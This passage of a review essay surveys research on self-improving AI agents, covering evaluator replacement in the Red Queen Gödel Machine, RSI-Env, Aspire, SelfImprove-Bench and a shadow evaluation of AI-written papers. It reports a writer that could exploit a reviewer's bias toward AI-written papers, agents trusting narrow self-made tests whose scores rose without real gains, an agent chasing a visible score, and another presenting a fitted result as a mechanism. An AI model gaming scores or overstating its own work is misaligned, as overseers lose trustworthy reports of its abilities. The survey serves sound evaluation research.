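People still supply the anchor: conference decisions for papers, experts' grades for proofs, and human verdicts on proposed software changes for the Polyglot code reviewer. Iacob and colleagues concede that a weak or biased anchor could produce poor evaluators, and that even a good anchor confines evaluators to its own boundary between good and bad work. The underlying model and the program that runs the search and keeps the scores also stay fixed.

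An anchor can also omit the kind of work that the evaluator will have to judge. The anchor for reviewers contains only human-written papers, so it could not reveal a bias toward AI-written ones. HGM-H's reviewer agreed with 88% of the decisions on held-out papers, more than any RQGM reviewer, but it accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. A writer trained against that reviewer could raise its score by exploiting this bias.

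Iacob and colleagues respond with an adversarial pool. When a reviewer loses its place, the program collects the AI-written papers that it had accepted, and reviewers in the next epoch earn part of their score by rejecting them. The formula is:

score = ½ × (share of good anchor papers accepted) + ¼ × (share of bad anchor papers rejected) + ¼ × (share of pool papers rejected)

The pool contains every paper the old reviewer accepted, and nobody checks whether those papers are bad. The formula therefore treats each acceptance as a mistake, even if the paper deserved it.

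### Whether the pool adds information or strictness

A reviewer can raise this score just by becoming stricter. For example, a reviewer that accepts 90% of the good anchor papers, rejects 60% of the bad ones and rejects none of the pool would score 0.45 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.60. One that accepts 70% of the good papers, rejects 80% of the bad ones and rejects 60% of the pool would score 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.70. Both have a balanced accuracy of 75% on the anchor, so the stricter reviewer scores 0.10 higher without being any better at telling good human papers from bad ones.

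The published results closely resemble this example. Before the pool came into use, RQGM's leading reviewer accepted 42% of the held-out human papers and agreed with 84% of the conferences' decisions. The reviewer that the pool favoured accepted 32% and agreed with 80%. It was also stricter with human papers and slightly less accurate, though the difference in accuracy was only four papers out of 100.

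The pool didn't lead the meta agent to invent a new standard of judgement either. The winning reviewer's instructions require a clear contribution and sound evidence, and warn it not to be "swayed by fluent writing alone". Those instructions appeared before any reviewer was replaced. The pool only changed which of the existing lines the search favoured.

The new reviewer did shift the balance between the two kinds of paper. It accepted 31% of the papers by RQGM's best writer and 32% of the human ones, which Iacob and colleagues describe as equally stringent. To do this, the reviewer needs more than general strictness. It also needs some way to tell the two kinds apart or to spot faults that are more common in AI-written papers. So the pool does contribute examples of what the agents produce, which the anchor lacks.

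But accepting both at the same rate is correct only if the AI-written papers are as good as the human ones. If the writer did no experiments, 31% may still be far too high. If some of its papers are better than typical submissions, the pool trains the reviewer to reject good work because an AI wrote it. The pool's labels can't distinguish these cases because they are based on a paper's origin and an earlier acceptance, and neither establishes the paper's quality.

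The pool also weakens the guarantee because its contents change at each replacement, which can change an evaluator's score even if the evaluator stays the same. If a new pool can change any evaluator's score by up to δ, the new evaluator's score under the new pool may be as much as 2η + δ lower than the old evaluator's score under the old pool.

Experts could read a sample of the pool and mark which papers deserved acceptance. Their labels would show whether the earlier reviewers had been wrong and give later reviewers examples from outside the original anchor. As the writers changed, the experts would have to label new samples.

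## RSI-Env and Aspire: improvement without a named benchmark

The Red Queen Gödel Machine can replace its evaluators, but people still label the anchor and the program still keeps score. Two projects from 2026, RSI-Env and Aspire, give the agent a goal, such as becoming a better physicist, instead of a test. The agent decides what to work on and how to find out whether it has improved. This bears on premise 1 of the ceiling argument, that a loop accumulates only changes that some test shows to be better.

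### How RSI-Env works

RSI-Env (Qu et al., November 2026) gives an agent a workspace where it can rewrite its harness, write training data and train new versions of its own model. The agent's files, journal and records of failed experiments carry over from round to round. The Host Controller, a separate program that the agent can't edit, runs the training service, stores every version and keeps the benchmarks private.

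When the agent submits a new version, the controller loads it and checks that it produces output. If it does, the new version takes over for the next round, even if it is no better. Qu and colleagues measure its abilities separately and don't use the results to decide whether to accept it. The DGM also kept low-scoring versions, but it used scores to decide which ones to build on.

Qu and colleagues set the goal in three ways:

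- An open goal asks the agent to improve its capabilities without losing any, and to choose the direction itself.
- A capability goal names a broad area, which can be reasoning, knowledge or "agentic" work (multi-step tasks that require tools).
- A benchmark goal names a particular benchmark and lets the agent request its score on it.

With an open goal or a capability goal, the agent never learns which benchmarks Qu and colleagues will use. In all three settings, the agent's instructions require it to write its own tests, compare versions and claim only improvements it has measured.

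The starting agent was Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, in a bare harness with one tool for running commands and another for summarising its history. The agent had ten rounds of up to three hours each.

### What the self-improving runs gained and lost

Qu and colleagues tested the final versions on 198 difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond), 30 competition mathematics problems (AIME 2026), 89 command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and 500 short factual questions (SimpleQA). They tried every item three times. The Terminal-Bench figures are the share of tasks passed at least once, and the other figures are averages. The last row combines three separate runs, one for each benchmark.

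| Goal | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| Open | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
| Reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Agentic | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% |
| Knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% |
| The benchmark in that column | | 60.0% | 18.0% | 65.6% |

With an open goal, the agent got better at science questions without anyone telling it to work on them. The gain is about three times the standard error from answering the same questions again, so it probably isn't due to chance variation in the answers. But it came from a single change to the harness. The agent worked for nearly 29 hours and kept testing and analysing failures after that change, but the controller registered no further version. The average of the four scores rose only from 53.2% to 54.0%.

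On Terminal-Bench, more guidance went with better results. The starting agent passed 11 of the 89 tasks. The final agents passed 8 with an open goal, 13 with an agentic goal and 16 with the benchmark itself as the goal. These small differences could be chance, and Qu and colleagues report only one result for each combination of goal and improver. The AIME scores are even harder to interpret, because there are only 30 problems. The open-goal run's 3.3-point gain is three more correct answers out of 90, and the two highest scores came from runs meant to improve something other than mathematics.

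SimpleQA is the exception to the pattern. An agent that could ask for its SimpleQA score ended 16 points below where it had started, while one told only to improve its use of knowledge gained six points. The drop was possible because the controller accepts any version that runs, even if its score is lower. The score could help only if the agent requested it, used part of its budget on it and drew the right conclusion. RSI-Env therefore works differently from the DGM's loop even when the benchmark is named.

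### Improving one ability and losing another

The knowledge run is the clearest case of one improved version producing the next. A change to the harness raised the SimpleQA score from 82.0% to 85.0%. The improved agent then wrote 48 training examples and trained its model on them, and the score reached 88.0%. This meets the looser definition of RSI. Nobody gave the original agent the same chance to train the model, so it is unclear whether the improved agent was better at training it.

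The same run lost 12 points on GPQA Diamond, although its instructions were to preserve other abilities. An agent that tests itself only on recalling facts won't detect a decline in its scientific reasoning. Testing on a few hundred varied questions before each submission would probably have revealed a drop that large.

Qu and colleagues also had stronger models improve the Qwen agent from outside. With an open goal, GPT-5.6 Sol used an hour and a quarter of the 30 hours available, went through ten versions of the harness, and left the agent worse on all four benchmarks. AIME accuracy fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. GPT-6 Astra took seven hours, and raised two scores and lowered the other two. In these runs, stronger models were not reliably better at improving the agent, perhaps partly because Sol spent so little time on it.

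A loop can therefore accumulate changes that have not passed any benchmark, but those changes are not necessarily improvements. Premise 1 mostly holds, since the successful runs did have tests. But the agents wrote those tests themselves and could change them at any time, so Premise 2 holds less well.

There is still a case for loose acceptance rules. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), a study of how agents' harnesses evolve, finds that stricter rules can discard useful alternatives and that the strongest available agent isn't always the best one to build on. The DGM's archive relied on the same idea, whereas RSI-Env builds on whichever version the controller accepted last.

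### Aspire: vague goals and hidden questions

*Aspire* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the same ability on a larger scale. Wu and colleagues point out that people often start with a vague aim, such as getting better at research, and have to work out what it means, what they lack and how to tell whether they are making progress. Aspire gives an agent one of six such goals in ordinary language. The agent chooses its own data and training methods, builds its own tests and decides when to run them. It can change its weights or its harness. Wu and colleagues then score the result on a hidden set of 520 items that experts wrote for the six goals.

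When the goal was vague, the agents shifted effort from searching for improvements to interpreting the goal. They routinely completed the whole cycle of training a model or editing a harness. But gains from training were rare and unstable, and the best harness any agent evolved scored below Qwen-Agent, a harness built by people.

Wu and colleagues found that the agents often trained on data that didn't match the goal and trusted their own tests, which were too narrow. Their scores on those tests rose without a corresponding gain on the hidden items. Further searching and training could also erase earlier improvements. Without a reliable score, the agents had no good way to tell which version was best and go back to it.

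The results look better when people choose the tasks. *Evo-Bench* (2026) had nine leading models rewrite harnesses and found gains of up to 16.6 points, which carried over well when a different model used the harness. It deliberately selected tasks on which a better harness makes a difference. That makes sense for comparing models at harness design, but it means people had already done part of the work that Aspire leaves to the agent. Even with tasks chosen this way, some of the gains levelled off early.

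### How far the gains carry over

An agent that improves on a named test may only be fitting itself to that test. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such gains extend by having agents improve themselves on one computer game and then play others. The model stayed fixed, but after each game the agent received its result and could revise its notes, tools or code. The study compared three methods: ACE, which keeps a playbook of written lessons; AHE, which also edits the harness; and Hyperagents, which can edit its own improver as well. Each method ran on six games, for a total of 18 cases.

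The score for each comparison is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved:

HCI = (score after − score before) / (reference score − score before)

Agents improved in 16 of the 18 cases on new instances of the same game at the same difficulty, and in 14 on harder instances. When they moved to a different game that called mainly for the same ability, such as planning, they improved in only nine. Only Hyperagents also played games that called for a different ability, with gains in five of eight cases. When agents replayed instances they had already seen, they did worse than the first time in eight of 18 cases, so they lost some of what they had learned.

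These counts are only a rough guide, since they treat tiny and large changes alike. The index, by contrast, exaggerates small changes when the agent starts close to the reference score. On the farming game, AHE's score on new instances fell from 1.105 to 1.080, which is a 34% loss on the index. Transfer was sometimes surprisingly good. Hyperagents that had practised only on the combat game did slightly better at farming than those that had practised farming.

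Xu and colleagues also split the agents' surviving changes into 915 items, of which 88% concerned prompts and memory and 12% the harness. None concerned the improver, even though Hyperagents was free to edit it. In the original Hyperagents experiments, by contrast, the meta agents built tools for tracking their own results. When Xu and colleagues had agents refine an existing harness and explicitly allowed them to change the improver, between 20% and 45% of the surviving changes did so. On the combat game, an agent allowed to change its improver scored 1.326, compared with 1.207 when the improver stayed fixed. It seems that agents able to improve their own way of working may not do so unless someone suggests it.

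Only 11% of the items were about exploring, compared with 61% about reasoning and 50% about planning (an item could count towards several categories). Xu and colleagues think the methods mainly fix problems that show up in past games and seldom look for a different approach. The agents received a score after every game, so a lack of feedback can't explain this.

### Research papers graded by the original authors

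AI research often has no automatic scorer, but most evidence about how well agents do it comes from the parts that have one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead used what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main question from a research paper that was not yet public, then had the paper's authors review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

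Ordinary peer review would have been a poor substitute because its decisions are inconsistent. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The Red Queen Gödel Machine's anchor for reviewers presumably contains similar noise.

Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was how the "personas" of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for model calls and as much additional computing as they thought necessary.

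The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to the choice of data and experiments, to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and to writing that was very hard to understand. The literature reviews impressed them, though, and the agents had run hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem without help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

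The agents' first ideas were also good. Both authors recognised approaches they had tried early on themselves. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them after weak results. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and concluded that no good detector was possible, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called a "proof by example" fallacy. It spent most of the remaining time documenting that claim.

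Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, the model used up its budget in just over two days, but it also ran experiments too small to be conclusive and contributed nothing new.

The evidence is thin because it covers only two research questions and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The team acknowledges that several core members were already known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. The team also could not use Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in AI research. But the reviewers' criticisms were specific, and the agents' own reviewers made many of the same ones.

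### A missing test or weak judgement

Agents that fail without a scorer may lack a way to measure their progress, or they may be bad at deciding what to try and when to give up. Much of the damage in RSI-Env and Aspire looks like a measurement problem, because the agents kept changes that harmed abilities they weren't checking.

A missing test is a less convincing explanation for the rejected papers, because the agents did have critics. A separate copy of the model reviewed each draft without seeing how the agent had produced it, and the agents could also send drafts to outside reviewing tools. In 15 rounds of revision, the internal reviewer never accepted a paper. It pointed out that the personas agent had hand-picked easy traits to study, and that the other agent's six failed attempts didn't prove its general claim. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither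 started again.

However, a reviewer that rejects everything gives little guidance about which draft is better. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case their reviews could serve as a training signal. But they concede that they can't tell whether the reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper. The reviews also listed the fatal problems alongside many trivial ones, and telling them apart takes judgement.

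Something similar happened when Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the agents' harness after some pilot runs. The model had full logs of what had gone wrong, but it made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to fix the underlying problems.

Agents can also fail to learn when the feedback is clear. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces a benchmark based on a complex board game and concludes that AI systems struggle to learn from experience. Kirgis and colleagues add that leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, played no better after 30 attempts, even though they could keep notes on what they had learned. These models had a test to learn from, because the rules of a game determine how well a player did.

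*EurekaBench* (2026) found a related weakness in agents that must experiment on simulated systems and explain how those systems work. One agent adjusted the strength of simulated nerve connections until the output matched a target, then presented the fitted result as the mechanism. In a simulated fusion reactor, GPT-6 Astra measured how the system responded to changes in temperature and density, but never explored whether a different kind of turbulence would improve the reactor's performance. *EurekaBench* concludes that agents are better at optimising a result than at designing experiments to resolve an uncertainty.

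### Better judgement with the same test

If judgement is the problem, training an agent to choose its experiments should help even when the scoring stays the same. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) tested this in simulated physics. An agent has a limited number of experiments in which to discover a law of motion, and it is scored on how well the law predicts data it hasn't seen. Across 100 matched tasks, the trained agent scored higher than the untrained version on 65, lower on 26 and the same on nine, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

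The improvement was modest. The number of perfect scores rose from eight to ten, and most of the gain came from recovering more of a law but not all of it. In one task, the training may have done harm. The trained agent kept collecting data that raised a score it could see but no longer helped distinguish between possible laws, while the untrained agent ran a few well-chosen checks and got a perfect result. Training on a visible score may have taught the agent to chase that score, but one pair of runs can't establish this.

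Agents do much better in research when they can measure every attempt. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. The agents started with a method that needs 3,290 steps to reach a set accuracy, and they knew a better one existed but had to find it. People competing on the same task claim to have done it in 2,600. Kirgis and colleagues' survey of earlier work lists a Prime Intellect experiment on this contest in which agents beat the human baseline. An agent with poor judgement can still succeed at such a task, because it can try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever works.

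That makes the two explanations hard to separate. Judgement is partly the ability to predict how an experiment will turn out without running it. An agent needs less of it when trials are quick and a program can score them, but has to rely on it to choose a direction when a trial takes a week or nobody can score the result.

My reading of the rejected papers would be too strong if it blamed judgement alone, but the record favours it as the larger cause.

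The agents had sound ideas, unspent money and written criticism identifying the main faults, but they still did not return to the ideas and test them properly. In RSI-Env and Aspire, the lack of a broad and reliable test was probably the bigger problem.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The question about unfamiliar data would suit a direct comparison, because a program can score a detector by how often it raises the alarm on datasets that really have changed and stays silent on those that haven't. Researchers could give the same question to four groups of agents:

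| | The agent chooses the direction | The original authors choose among the agent's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| No scorer | The shadow evaluation as it was | Tests whether better judgement is enough |
| Scores on hidden datasets | Tests whether a scorer is enough | Shows what the agent can do with both |

If agents given a scorer found a detector about as good as the authors' own, the lack of a scorer would have been the main obstacle. If they still abandoned their best ideas on the first day, but did well once the authors had picked a direction, the obstacle would be the agents' judgement. Each group would need many runs, and the authors could choose only among the agent's own ideas, so that their knowledge of the answer could reach the agent only through that choice.

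The number of scored attempts would also matter. An agent with thousands of attempts could find a good detector by trial and error, so the experiment would be a poor test of its judgement. It would have to choose more carefully if it had only ten. Running the comparison with both limits would show how much judgement a good scorer can replace.

A similar change to RSI-Env would take fewer resources. Qu and colleagues could repeat the SimpleQA run several times, with the controller rejecting any version that scored lower than the one before. If the 16-point loss disappeared, the original acceptance rule would have caused it. If the score stayed at 82%, the agent would be failing to find improvements even with a test to guide it.

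It is also uncertain how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two members of the shadow evaluation team predict fast progress on work that a program can check, such as making existing systems more efficient. They don't expect that alone to produce broad self-improvement, but they concede that the weakness they found may not limit AI progress. They plan to repeat the evaluations regularly with newer models, which should show how quickly agents' research judgement improves.
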